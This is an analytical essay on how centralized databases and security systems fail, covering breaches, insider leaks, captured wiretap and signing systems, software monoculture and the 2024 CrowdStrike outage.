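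Dray Agha of the security company Huntress, quoted by Martin, blamed the inherent risk of centralized national databases that private companies can query directly. Centralization is only part of the explanation. Banks, insurers and employers have practical reasons to check people against a national register, but the Danish register let a very small user read nearly all of it.

### Breaches through side systems

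The Defense Manpower Data Center, one of the Pentagon's main stores of personnel data, holds more than 60 million records on troops, civilian employees, contractors, veterans and their families. Intruders had access to one of its systems from October 2025 until July 2026 and reached data on 2.76 million living people and 294,000 who had died, according to ABC News' *Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people* (2026). The data included Social Security numbers and job details. Officials said in September that they had found no evidence of misuse.

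Whittaker (2026) reports in *What can we learn from the data breaches of FBI and Pentagon* that the intruders got in through a file transfer tool, where the records were stored unencrypted. One victim had retired from the Air Force in the early 2000s. Whittaker notes that criminals have targeted such tools before, because organizations use them to send large files and then forget to delete the copies. Such a copy has much of the main store's value but little of its protection. In this case, the copy's separation from the main store also limited the damage, since the intruders seem to have reached only what was in the tool.

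Two Marines affected by the breach filed a class-action lawsuit against the Pentagon in October, claiming that it had ignored security flaws beforehand (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon ignored cybersecurity flaws before data breach, Marines’ lawsuit says*).

Latvia's road traffic agency noticed its breach much sooner, but hackers still took data from payment receipts going back to 2008 by exploiting a flaw in a system exposed to the internet. The receipts covered more than 1.2 million people, about two-thirds of the population, and 200,000 businesses and other organizations, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Latvian officials resign after cyberattack exposes data on 1.2 million people*. They contained ID numbers, license plates, payments and some addresses, but no passwords, phone numbers or email addresses.

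The agency's head said that its own staff discovered the attack and stopped it within several hours, and that the contractor monitoring part of its network had raised no alarm. The contractor replied that it was responsible for only some of the systems and that it was too early to assign blame. Latvia's cybersecurity response team found that the agency had not met several mandatory security requirements. The supervisory board resigned on August 19, and the head said he would leave once he had helped with the investigation.

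The agency had little need to keep eighteen years of receipts on a system that anyone on the internet could reach. Deleting old data directly makes a store less valuable to attackers, and it doesn't depend on staff acting quickly. It isn't always possible, because fraud models learn from past cases and investigators need old files, but the Latvian receipts and the Pentagon's forgotten copies could have been deleted with little loss.

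The FBI lost personnel data in September 2026 through a server running human-resources software. The hacking group ShinyHunters said it had taken data on almost all of the bureau's agents and on job applicants. Whittaker reports that the stolen data included psychiatric assessments and job assignments in counterespionage. The affected system was unclassified, but the FBI is treating every employee's personal information as compromised. A system's classification is a poor guide to how valuable its contents would be to a foreign intelligence service that combined them with other stolen files.

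### Intrusions whose damage is still unknown

Defenses use records such as personnel files, population registers and payment receipts to identify people, but the records aren't defenses themselves. Two intrusions in November 2026 hit data stores that governments keep to catch criminals.

The FBI's National Crime Information Center pools records on fugitives, warrants, missing people and stolen property for federal, state and local police. The FBI is investigating an apparent hack of the database, according to ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026). Greig (2026) wrote in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* that sources dated the attack to Thursday, November 19. CNN had the story the next day, so the attack was discovered soon after its reported date, though the intruders may have got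 in earlier.

The breach could affect anyone who has been arrested or reported missing, according to *Latest hack of FBI puts personal records at risk* (Sabin, 2026). On November 24, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, confirmed the investigation but wouldn't say who was responsible or what they had obtained (Starks, 2026, *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation*). Changing the records could be worse than copying them, because a thief with a copy could learn who is wanted, but someone who could edit the database could remove a warrant or add a false one. Neither the FBI nor its sources have said whether the intruders could edit the records.

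The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the US counterpart of the fraud-intelligence bodies in India. Banks, casinos and other businesses send it reports of suspicious activity and large cash transactions. On November 24 it announced that someone had gained access to "a limited subset of its systems" and that it had taken some systems offline. Investigators had found no evidence of a breach of the main reporting database or the database of company owners, according to *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026).

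Otto (2026) reported on November 25, in *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*, that FinCEN had not disclosed how the intruders got in, how long they stayed or whether they took any data. If the early finding holds, a central defense contained this intrusion, perhaps because its most valuable databases were separate from the systems the intruders reached. The shutdown still delayed some banks' filings, so FinCEN extended their deadlines and asked those with urgent reports to call a hotline. A breach of the database itself would be far more serious, because launderers could learn which accounts banks had reported.

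Organizations that keep their own records can still be exposed together if they share a network. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Japan Network Breach Puts 246,000 People at Risk* that a flaw in a network shared by Japanese government bodies may have exposed personal information on 246,000 workers at 23 organizations. If that one flaw opened a way into all 23 stores, keeping them separate gave the workers little protection.

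Attackers can also turn a monitoring system against the people it protects, as when intruders take over equipment built for police wiretaps.

### People who already have access

An insider already has access, so spending more to keep outsiders out does little to stop one. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American agencies came under pressure to share more intelligence. The State Department's diplomatic cables became available to hundreds of thousands of people over a classified network. In the spring of 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, used a simple program to automate the downloads and copied more than 250,000 cables.

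No system raised an alarm. The Army found out in May, when a hacker Manning had confided in reported the conversation. By then WikiLeaks had the cables, and it began publishing them that November. The State Department responded by cutting off the classified network's access to its cable database, and so gave up the sharing that pooling the cables was meant to achieve.

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, copied files from its networks while working in Hawaii. In 2016, the House Intelligence Committee estimated that he took about 1.5 million documents, far more than journalists have published. The agency did not stop him before newspapers began printing stories from the files in June 2013.

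Manning and Snowden were both entitled to read many secret documents, but neither job required copying so many. A limit on how much one account can take addresses this, as it would have in Denmark. The limit is somewhat inconvenient for the defender, and a patient insider can stay under it, but doing so takes time, which gives the defender longer to notice. Such a limit makes a merged store less of a single point of failure without breaking it up.

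### Losing the data without a thief

On September 26, 2025, a lithium battery caught fire at a data center in Daejeon that housed much of the South Korean government's computing. The fire and the shutdown that followed took more than 600 government systems offline, including mobile identity cards and post-office banking. Officials restored some within days, but others took weeks.

The fire also destroyed a shared drive holding about 858 terabytes of civil servants' work. The government had no copy elsewhere because it had judged the drive too large to back up. Nobody stole anything, and the drive's value to attackers didn't matter. Only a second copy in another place would have protected the data.

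Backing up a data store protects it against destruction but makes theft more likely. Suppose a store has a 1% chance per year of theft and a 0.1% chance of destruction. A second, equally protected copy at a distant site cuts the chance of losing everything to one in a million, if the sites fail independently, but nearly doubles the chance of theft, to about 2%. The second copy is probably worthwhile for a national registry, particularly if the operator encrypts it and keeps the key elsewhere. It may not be worthwhile for files that officials could reconstruct and that would do great harm if stolen.

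### What a list of large breaches leaves out

Supporters of centralization can fairly object that these cases were chosen because they were large. Thieves constantly breach small stores, but those breaches rarely make the news. A hundred small agencies might have lost the same records over ten years without anyone adding up the total. A list of large breaches can't show that centralizing raised the breach rate, because it leaves out both the small breaches and the large stores that were never breached.

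American health-care data gives an idea of how many breaches go unnoticed, because the law requires organizations to report breaches of any size. In 2022 they reported 626 breaches that each affected at least 500 people and about 64,000 smaller ones, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' report to Congress. The smaller ones made up 99% of the total, so the objection is right about how many go unnoticed.

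However, the small breaches affected about 260,000 people and the large ones about 42 million, so the unseen breaches add less than 1% to the total. The size of a breach doesn't always match the size of the store, though. A big hospital may send one letter to the wrong address, and a small clinic can lose 10,000 records at once. These figures show that most of the harm comes from large breaches, but not whether merging the clinics would reduce it.

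By a rough estimate, national registries are breached less often than the news suggests. Martin lists population-scale breaches in Israel in 2006, Turkey in 2016, India in 2018 and Argentina in 2021, before Denmark's in 2026. If a hundred countries ran such registries throughout those two decades, five breaches would be one per 400 registry-years, or 0.25% a year, well below the 1% a year for the merged store in the earlier example. But the number of countries is a guess, Martin's list isn't complete, and a foreign intelligence service that copies a registry has good reason to keep the theft secret. The true rate could easily be several times higher.

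A better test would compare organizations of different sizes. Spencer Wheatley, Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette did this in *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy* (2016), using breaches from 2000 to 2015. They found that the frequency and severity of breaches each grew roughly as organization size to the power 0.6.

By this rule, an organization a hundred times larger than another has about 16 times as many breaches, and its breaches are about 16 times as large, so it loses about 250 times as many records. A hundred of the smaller organizations together have a hundred times as many breaches as one of them and lose a hundred times as many records. The large organization therefore has far fewer breaches than the hundred small ones combined, but on average it loses about two and a half times as many records.

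That result counts against centralization, though not by a wide margin, and underreporting by small organizations could reverse it. Breaches at large organizations are more likely to become public. If small organizations disclose fewer than about 40% of the breaches that large ones would, centralization's disadvantage disappears. The study also compared existing organizations, and large companies hold many separate systems and don't usually specialize in protecting data, so a purpose-built national store might do better. It might also do worse, because it would be a more obvious target than a large retailer.

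Other figures also show the rate rising with size, though more slowly than size does. In the British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, 43% of all businesses and 74% of large ones reported a breach or attack in the previous year. Most of these were phishing attempts, and large firms have more staff to notice them.

Wheatley and colleagues found that a breach of more than 50,000 records had about a 10% chance of exceeding ten million, which makes the tail loss more worrying than the average. In such a distribution, a few breaches account for most of the records lost, and merging stores increases how large the next breach can be. So how much of a merged store one successful attack can take matters more than how often the store is attacked. The Danish intruder got about 80% of the register through one small company's account, while the Pentagon's intruders had nine months and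 still seem to have reached only the files in one transfer tool.

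## Can attackers take over a security system and use it?

An intruder who takes over a security system can use its powers rather than just copy its records. For example, someone who controlled India's phone-number risk indicator could mark a fraudster's number as safe or get an honest merchant's payments rejected.

Security products also tend to have more access than anything else on a network. Antivirus software reads every file, network-monitoring software often stores the passwords of the machines it watches, and wiretap equipment can copy any call. Other computers automatically accept commands from these products. An attacker who takes over such a system doesn't have to break into the machines it protects one by one.

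### Wiretap equipment

Many countries require phone companies to build their networks so that police with a warrant can listen to calls. From about August 2004 to March 2005, unknown intruders used this capability to tap more than a hundred phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including those of the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several of his ministers.

Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair* (2007). Vodafone's telephone switches, from the Swedish company Ericsson, had a software feature for copying calls to the police. Vodafone had not bought the companion program that handles police requests and keeps a record of them. The intruders installed hidden software that turned on the copying feature and sent the copied calls to their own prepaid phones.

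In January 2005 the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. Ericsson investigated the failures and found the hidden program in March. Vodafone removed it within days, which warned the intruders and made them harder to trace. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for an American who had worked at the embassy in Athens.

A 1994 law requires American phone companies to support wiretaps. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had gained access to the systems the companies use for these wiretaps. The following month the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers working for China had stolen customers' call records and copied some of the information that police had sought under court orders. The hackers had also accessed the private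 communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

A list of wiretap targets is valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it shows which of its spies the other side has discovered. But the wiretap systems may not have been the hackers' main goal. Fortune (2024) reported that officials had come to think the hackers wanted wide access to Americans' information through the phone networks generally. It is also unclear whether they listened to politicians through the wiretap equipment or by some other route. Salt Typhoon is therefore good evidence that an attacker can steal data from a wiretap system, but weaker evidence than the Greek case that an attacker can operate one.

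*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the hackers breached at least nine American providers, including Verizon and AT&T, and targeted Donald Trump's phone while he was running for president. A report that CISA commissioned in 2022 had found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks, and CISA kept it from the public for four years.

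Senator Ron Wyden argues that if CISA had published the report in 2022, Congress could have set mandatory security standards in time to prevent the hacks, but this is hard to confirm. One weakness the report described was in an old signaling system that phone networks use to route calls and messages. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used this system for some early scouting but not to get in. Mandatory standards might have closed the routes they used to get in, but only if Congress had written them broadly.

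Removing a foreign power's access has also proved slow. In August 2026, House investigators found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data-center space and network connections in the United States, despite years of federal restrictions. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* that one carrier's network appeared in the routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, though that doesn't show that the carrier knew about the hacking.

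Intruders have also reached the FBI's side of the wiretap system. On February 17, 2026, the bureau noticed unusual activity on its Digital Collection System Network, which is unclassified but holds the results of surveillance orders, according to Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the network also held personal details of people under investigation and that the FBI later classed the breach as a "major incident". Unnamed sources told reporters that investigators suspected Chinese state-backed hackers, according to CPO Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Accused of Security Breach Involving FBI Surveillance Systems*. None of these accounts shows that the intruders could order wiretaps.

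### The argument over lawful access

Police in several countries want a similar way into encrypted phones and messages. The best-known case against it is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and thirteen other computer scientists, who call such a system "exceptional access".

Many messaging services create a new key for each conversation and then delete it, so a thief who steals today's key can't read last month's messages. Exceptional access for police would end that protection, because someone would have to keep a key that still opens old messages. The company, the police or a third party would hold keys to everyone's data, and anyone who stole them would have the same access as the police. The paper also warns that the extra code would add flaws, and that a phone company selling in many countries would have to decide which governments get a key.

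Later in 2015 the network-equipment company Juniper found that someone had secretly changed the software in its firewalls, the devices that guard a network's connection to the internet. The software included a random-number generator designed by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Cryptographers had warned since 2007 that whoever chose one of the generator's constants might be able to predict its output and so read encrypted traffic. The intruders replaced Juniper's constant with another. Many cryptographers believe the NSA intended the generator as a backdoor, a secret way for the agency to read traffic, though the agency has never confirmed it. If they are right, the intruders adapted the NSA's backdoor for their own use.

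Officials who want lawful access reply that they aren't asking for a secret entrance. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said in 2014 that he wanted a "front door" with clear rules in law. In 2019 the US attorney general, William Barr, argued that no product is perfectly secure. He asked whether it is reasonable to protect criminals from the police in order to raise the share of foreseeable threats a system stops from 99% to 99.5%.

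Barr treats the missing half a percent as a small loss spread over many users. Abelson and his colleagues fear a loss that reaches everyone at once, because one stolen key would open every phone. Both could be right, since a system can have a low average loss and a small chance of a terrible one.

In 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ proposed something more specific, that a messaging company quietly add the police to a suspect's conversation as an extra participant, case by case and under a legal order. There would be no master key to steal, and governments would have no direct access.

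This answers the objection about stored keys. But the company would need a way to add a listener that users can't see, and an intruder who took control of that function could do what the intruders did in Greece. The proposal makes a mass theft of old messages less likely but still leaves the company able to tap anyone. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the company guards this ability.

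Salt Typhoon changed some officials' advice. In December 2024 a senior CISA official urged Americans to use encrypted calls and messages. The FBI recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, meaning encryption that still lets a company decrypt messages when a court orders it.

### Stockpiled attack tools

Intelligence agencies also keep software flaws secret to break into other people's computers. Anderson had imagined an agency that found a flaw in Windows and kept quiet about it. The NSA kept quiet about such a flaw and exploited it with a tool it called EternalBlue. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years.

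In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools. In March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, Microsoft fixed the flaw exploited by one of the tools, EternalBlue. The group published EternalBlue a month later.

On May 12, North Korean hackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. The attack forced the British health service to cancel about 19,000 appointments, and the government estimated the cost to the service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage run to several billion dollars. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, which began as an attack on Ukraine and spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10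 billion.

The NSA's tool, EternalBlue, was only partly responsible for this damage. Computers with Microsoft's fix were safe from EternalBlue, and Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected health organization was running unpatched or outdated Windows. NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords, so it could have done much of its damage without the tool.

An agency can justify keeping a flaw secret if nobody else is likely to find it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organization RAND studied about 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated 15% to 20% for a different set of flaws. At a constant yearly rate, the chance that someone else would find a flaw within five years would be about 25% on RAND's estimate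 and between 56% and 67% on the other.

These figures don't account for the risk of theft. Someone who steals the stockpile gets every flaw in it along with working tools, while someone who discovers a flaw independently has only that flaw and still has to build the attack. An agency that judges each flaw separately can therefore conclude that every one is worth keeping, even when the whole collection is too dangerous to hold.

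### Security and monitoring software

Orion, made by the American company SolarWinds, lets an organization monitor its whole network from one place. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in Orion's updates. SolarWinds digitally signed the updates, which verified that they came from the company, and about 18,000 customers installed them.

The attackers then chose whom to spy on. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among the victims, or roughly 0.6% of the 18,000 customers with the bad update. If the attackers had wanted to destroy data, as NotPetya's makers did, they could have tried it on all of them. The first bad updates went out in March, and nobody raised the alarm until December, when the security company FireEye found the code while investigating a break-in on its own network.

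In March 2026, attackers took over Trivy, a widely used free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Many developers run it automatically each time they build their software. The attackers published a malicious version of it that stole passwords and keys from the systems where it ran. Aqua had replaced its credentials after an earlier intrusion, but not all at once, which apparently let the attackers keep their access.

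The most expensive case so far is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026. An exchange holds its customers' coins and pays them out on request. Each payment needs a signature made with a private key, which is a secret number. Binance kept its keys inside a signing service, and its *Security Incident Update* the next day reported no evidence that any key had leaked. According to Donnelly's *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (2026), the attacker didn't need a key because Binance's own systems signed every payment the attacker wrote.

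The attack took five months to prepare. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool that contained malware. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already learned who worked with whom. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and used a fake company to hold several rounds of interviews. The last step was a coding test that infected the engineer's computer. These details come from Binance's own report, as described in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

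On October 20 the attackers used the infected computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to send their instructions to the signing service. They emptied five wallets of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes and then moved on to other coins.

The FBI and the Secret Service blamed the Binance theft on the North Korean group TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it. Other companies froze about $2.7 billion of the stolen money, and by mid-November the Justice Department had court approval to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of that (Greig, 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*). Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses.

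Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the AI tool was the only new part of the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal says that none of the other steps, such as the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, required AI. Few security experts have asked how attackers could use a victim's AI, despite years of concern about the AI that attackers bring themselves.

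Segal has a commercial interest, since Cybore's product detects suspicious activity on video calls, but his list fits Binance's account. It is unclear how much the tool mattered, because neither Segal nor Constantin describes what it was for or what the attackers did with it. An ordinary administration program might have served them just as well. AI assistants make this kind of theft easier if companies let them act on many employees' computers, because an attacker who can instruct the assistant can reach all of those computers.

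### Is capture the price of a powerful defense?

In each of these cases the attackers gained an ability that the defender had built on purpose. A wiretap system has to copy calls, and a signing service has to sign payments. On this view, safeguards can make capture less likely but can't remove the danger, because anyone who takes the operator's place can do whatever the operator can. Some of the victims were also unusually skilled. If the NSA couldn't protect its own tools and FireEye couldn't keep intruders out, a bank or a health ministry shouldn't expect to do better.

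One reply is that most of the victims had neglected ordinary precautions. In December 2024 Anne Neuberger, a White House security official, said that at one company Salt Typhoon had taken over a single administrator account that had access to more than 100,000 routers. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA still hadn't effectively reduced the number of people with powerful accounts, three years after Edward Snowden took its files. Vodafone had the means to tap phones but not the program that records who ordered the taps.

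This kind of evidence is weaker than it looks, because investigators can find a missing precaution after almost any break-in, and organizations that attackers never took over are surely missing some too. A fair test would compare targets that faced the same attack with and without a given safeguard.

The SolarWinds attack is good evidence that capturing a component doesn't have to mean capturing everything that depends on it. In 2021 CISA told Senator Wyden that customers who had blocked their Orion servers from contacting the outside internet had suffered no further intrusion, although they had installed the same malicious update from SolarWinds as other customers. The precaution was old and inexpensive, but CISA added that it wasn't practical for every agency.

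Limits on withdrawal speed can help in the same way. Most of Binance's money left in about twenty minutes, according to Donnelly. If the signing service had needed a second person's approval above $500 million an hour, the attackers could have taken about $170 million in that time. But customers trying to withdraw during a panic would also have to wait, which may deepen the panic.

Requiring two people to approve a dangerous action helps only if an attacker can't use one person's computer to get into the other's. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over any one engineer's computer. If the two approvers' computers are independent, the chance of taking over both is 1%. But if a shared internal tool gives an attacker who has either computer a 50% chance of getting into the other, the chance of taking over both rises to 10%, the same as with a single approver.

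These safeguards work best when misuse is visible. Binance's customers would have noticed missing coins even if its staff hadn't, just as Thai merchants noticed frozen accounts. But people don't notice that their phones are tapped, and companies don't notice that their monitoring software is sending data abroad. The known takeovers of such systems lasted for months, and there are probably others that nobody has found, so a wiretap system with no known breach may not be safe.

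The operator's logs may not help either, because an intruder who controls a machine can often control what it records. In Greece, for example, the intruders' software hid itself from the switch's operators. Logs are more reliable for detecting a takeover if the machine sends them to a separate system, where different administrators compare active taps with court warrants.

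## What happens when many organizations rely on the same security provider?

The SolarWinds attackers got malicious code into 18,000 organizations because all of them ran the same monitoring software. Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about how dangerous such a monoculture is and whether using a mix of products would be safer.

### The argument over monoculture

The best-known warning came from *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). By one estimate, Microsoft Windows then had more than 97% of the market, so nearly all computers shared the same flaws. The paper describes two threats to a whole society. An attacker can hit a unique, essential system, such as airport flight control, but a government knows where those systems are and can pay to guard them. An attacker can also infect one ordinary computer with a worm, a program that copies itself to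 other computers. Worms spread fastest among identical computers because a worm's maker doesn't have to guess what the next computer is like.

Backup computers don't help much if they have the same flaw, because the same worm can infect them. Geer and colleagues compared the remedy to growing more than one crop, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or a government.

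Dave Aucsmith replied in Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003) that diversity is expensive. Airlines, he said, standardize their aircraft despite the risk that a design defect will ground a whole type, because this makes aircraft cheaper to buy, operate and maintain. Aucsmith (2003), in *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, also questioned what counts as "essentially the same software", because copies of Windows differ in version and configuration. Neither side was neutral, since Aucsmith worked at Microsoft and the trade association that published the warning had spoken out against the company during antitrust proceedings.

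Bruce Schneier, who had signed the 2003 warning, was more skeptical of it by 2010. In *Software Monoculture*, he noted that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of the more than a billion computers it could have reached, partly because those computers had different firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. He also thought one system locked down by experts was far safer than two run by people who knew each one less well.

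Schneier's other objection was that a network is about as secure as its weakest component, so a second system can give attackers another way in. Suppose every operating system has an independent 5% chance per year of a flaw that lets a worm take over all the computers running it. A company with one system has a 5% chance of losing all its computers. If it runs two, with half its computers on each, its average loss is the same, but the chance of losing at least half rises to 9.75% and the chance of losing all of them falls to 0.25%. If an intruder in one half can always get into the other, the chance of losing all of them is 9.75%, so a single system would be safer.

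Cowan (2003), in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, estimated that an attacker needs about twice the effort to defeat two different systems as to defeat one, but that a defender also needs about twice the effort to deploy two.

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Birman and Schneider argued that the usual fear of monocultures oversimplifies the problem. They had organized a workshop on the US Air Force's plan to run nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop's findings, in Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), divide attacks into three types.

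| Type of attack | What the attacker exploits | Which is safer? |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A mistake in how someone set up the computer | Identical systems, because experts can set up one configuration carefully |
| Technology | A programming or design error in the software | Diverse systems, because they don't all share the error |
| Trust | One computer's willingness to accept requests from another | Identical systems, because diverse ones offer more ways in |

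Birman and Schneider believed, though they had no data to confirm it, that configuration attacks were the most common, which favored the Air Force's plan. They expected attackers to move on to programming errors once the plan had removed the easy mistakes.

To prepare for that, they wanted the Air Force to keep the same software everywhere but have each computer arrange it differently in memory. An attack written for one arrangement usually crashes the program on computers that use another, instead of taking it over. With 256 possible arrangements, a worm that tries only one would capture about 4,000 out of a million computers and crash programs on most of the rest. That is much better than losing a million, but widespread crashes can also be a disaster, as Birman and Schneider recognized for combat systems.

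Running identical software can also help users protect each other. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed in *Application Communities* that copies of the same program monitor themselves for attacks and warn the other copies. Large security companies now do something similar, using what they learn from one customer's computers to protect other customers.

### Why buyers choose the same product

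Rosenzweig (2021), in *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, attributes uniformity mostly to cost. An organization that uses one system pays less to buy and maintain it, trains its staff only once, and has less trouble making programs work together. Government buyers also tend to stay with their current supplier. Rosenzweig cites a study in which Microsoft had 85% of the US government's market for office software. Geer and colleagues wrote that people who exchange files need the same programs, and that Microsoft had deliberately made its products hard to replace.

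Most of these reasons make sense for the buyer. But a buyer who chooses the most popular product also makes any failure of that product a little larger, and the added harm falls mostly on other people. Few buyers will pay extra to prevent that, just as Varian's computer user wouldn't spend $1 to protect Amazon. Rosenzweig considers the risk manageable for most organizations but not for national defense, and wants defense agencies to buy from more than one supplier.

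Pooled data improves security products, so the most popular one may be the best, and each new buyer makes it slightly better.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike updates the program itself and also frequently sends it small files containing rules for spotting new attack techniques. On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world.

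CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mistake made months earlier. In February, a new version of Falcon added a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. Each rule could refer to 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. Falcon didn't need the missing value at first because the early rules, including the ones CrowdStrike used for testing, accepted anything in the 21st place.

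One of the rules in the July file required a particular value for the 21st input. CrowdStrike's checking software approved the file because it assumed there would be 21 inputs. On customers' computers, Falcon had a list of only 20, tried to read the 21st from memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had sent the file to millions of computers at once instead of trying it on a small group first. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes.

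If this error occurs in an ordinary program, the program closes and the user can reopen it. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error stops the whole computer. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies accept this risk. Software in the kernel can observe the whole system and start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs. It is also hard to switch off, even for an intruder with administrator rights.

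That early start also made the damage hard to repair. Many computers loaded Falcon when they restarted, read the bad file and crashed again. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave customers a manual fix for computers that couldn't stay online long enough to receive the corrected file. Someone had to start each computer in a restricted mode and delete the bad file. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by July 29.

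### How under 1% of computers did so much harm

The CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Excluding Microsoft, Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimated that the update disrupted a quarter of Fortune 500 companies and cost them $5.4 billion. Parametrix sells outage insurance, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* points out that the estimate covers only direct losses to those companies. The worldwide total must be higher.

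The affected 1% of Windows computers were concentrated in businesses, because home users, who own a large share of all Windows computers, rarely buy Falcon. CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 business customers, including almost 60% of the Fortune 500, according to Fortune (2024). The outage disrupted every airline in the Fortune 500 and cost them an average of $143 million each, compared with $6 million for each affected manufacturer, according to Parametrix (2024). Health-care companies lost the most in total, at $1.9 billion.

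In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) looked for the outage's effects on American hospitals by checking which of their internet services stopped responding. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 were used directly in patient care, such as systems for viewing scans and monitoring fetuses. Most hospital services came back within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. The method can't confirm that CrowdStrike caused every disruption or that doctors had no other way to reach patient records.

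Organizations also depend on each other, so a product with a small market share can cause widespread disruption when it fails. Suppose a surgery can go ahead only if ten organizations are working, including the hospital, the laboratory and the blood supplier. If each has a 10% chance of using the failed product, there is about a 65% chance that at least one is down.

This complicates the comparison with farming. When half the farms lose their crop, people can eat what the other half grew, but an operation that needs all ten organizations can't go ahead if one of them is down. If the ten use different security products, and each product fails one day in a thousand, at least one organization is down about 1% of the time. If all ten share one product, they are down only 0.1% of the time. Diversity therefore hurts when all the organizations have to work at once, although it helps when they can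 stand in for each other, as two hospitals in the same city can.

The outage gave Geer and colleagues some support. The bad file crashed only Windows computers, and Parametrix found that software companies, which mostly run Linux in the cloud, were among the least affected. An airline with half its check-in desks on another operating system could have kept some desks open.

According to heise online's *Microsoft wants to make Windows drivers more secure*, Microsoft has since worked to reduce how much outside software runs in the kernel, and cites its work with antivirus companies as a success. If a security product runs outside the kernel, a bad file should crash only that product, although intruders may find the product easier to switch off. Security companies would also depend more on Microsoft, which sells a competing product.

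### The outages of November 2026

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists a series of failures in a single week.

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft 365, including email, worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
| November 13 | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, grounding flights nationwide for more than four hours | A malfunction in that network |
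| November 16 | Transactions at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| November 17 | The NSA's internal network for classified information | Maintenance, according to the agency |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

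Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave a more specific cause for the NSA outage. In October, authorities urgently told organizations to update PHP, a programming language behind many websites, after AI had helped find serious flaws in it. Clayton said some systems, including the NSA's, had not come back up after the patching. The disruption lasted three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026).

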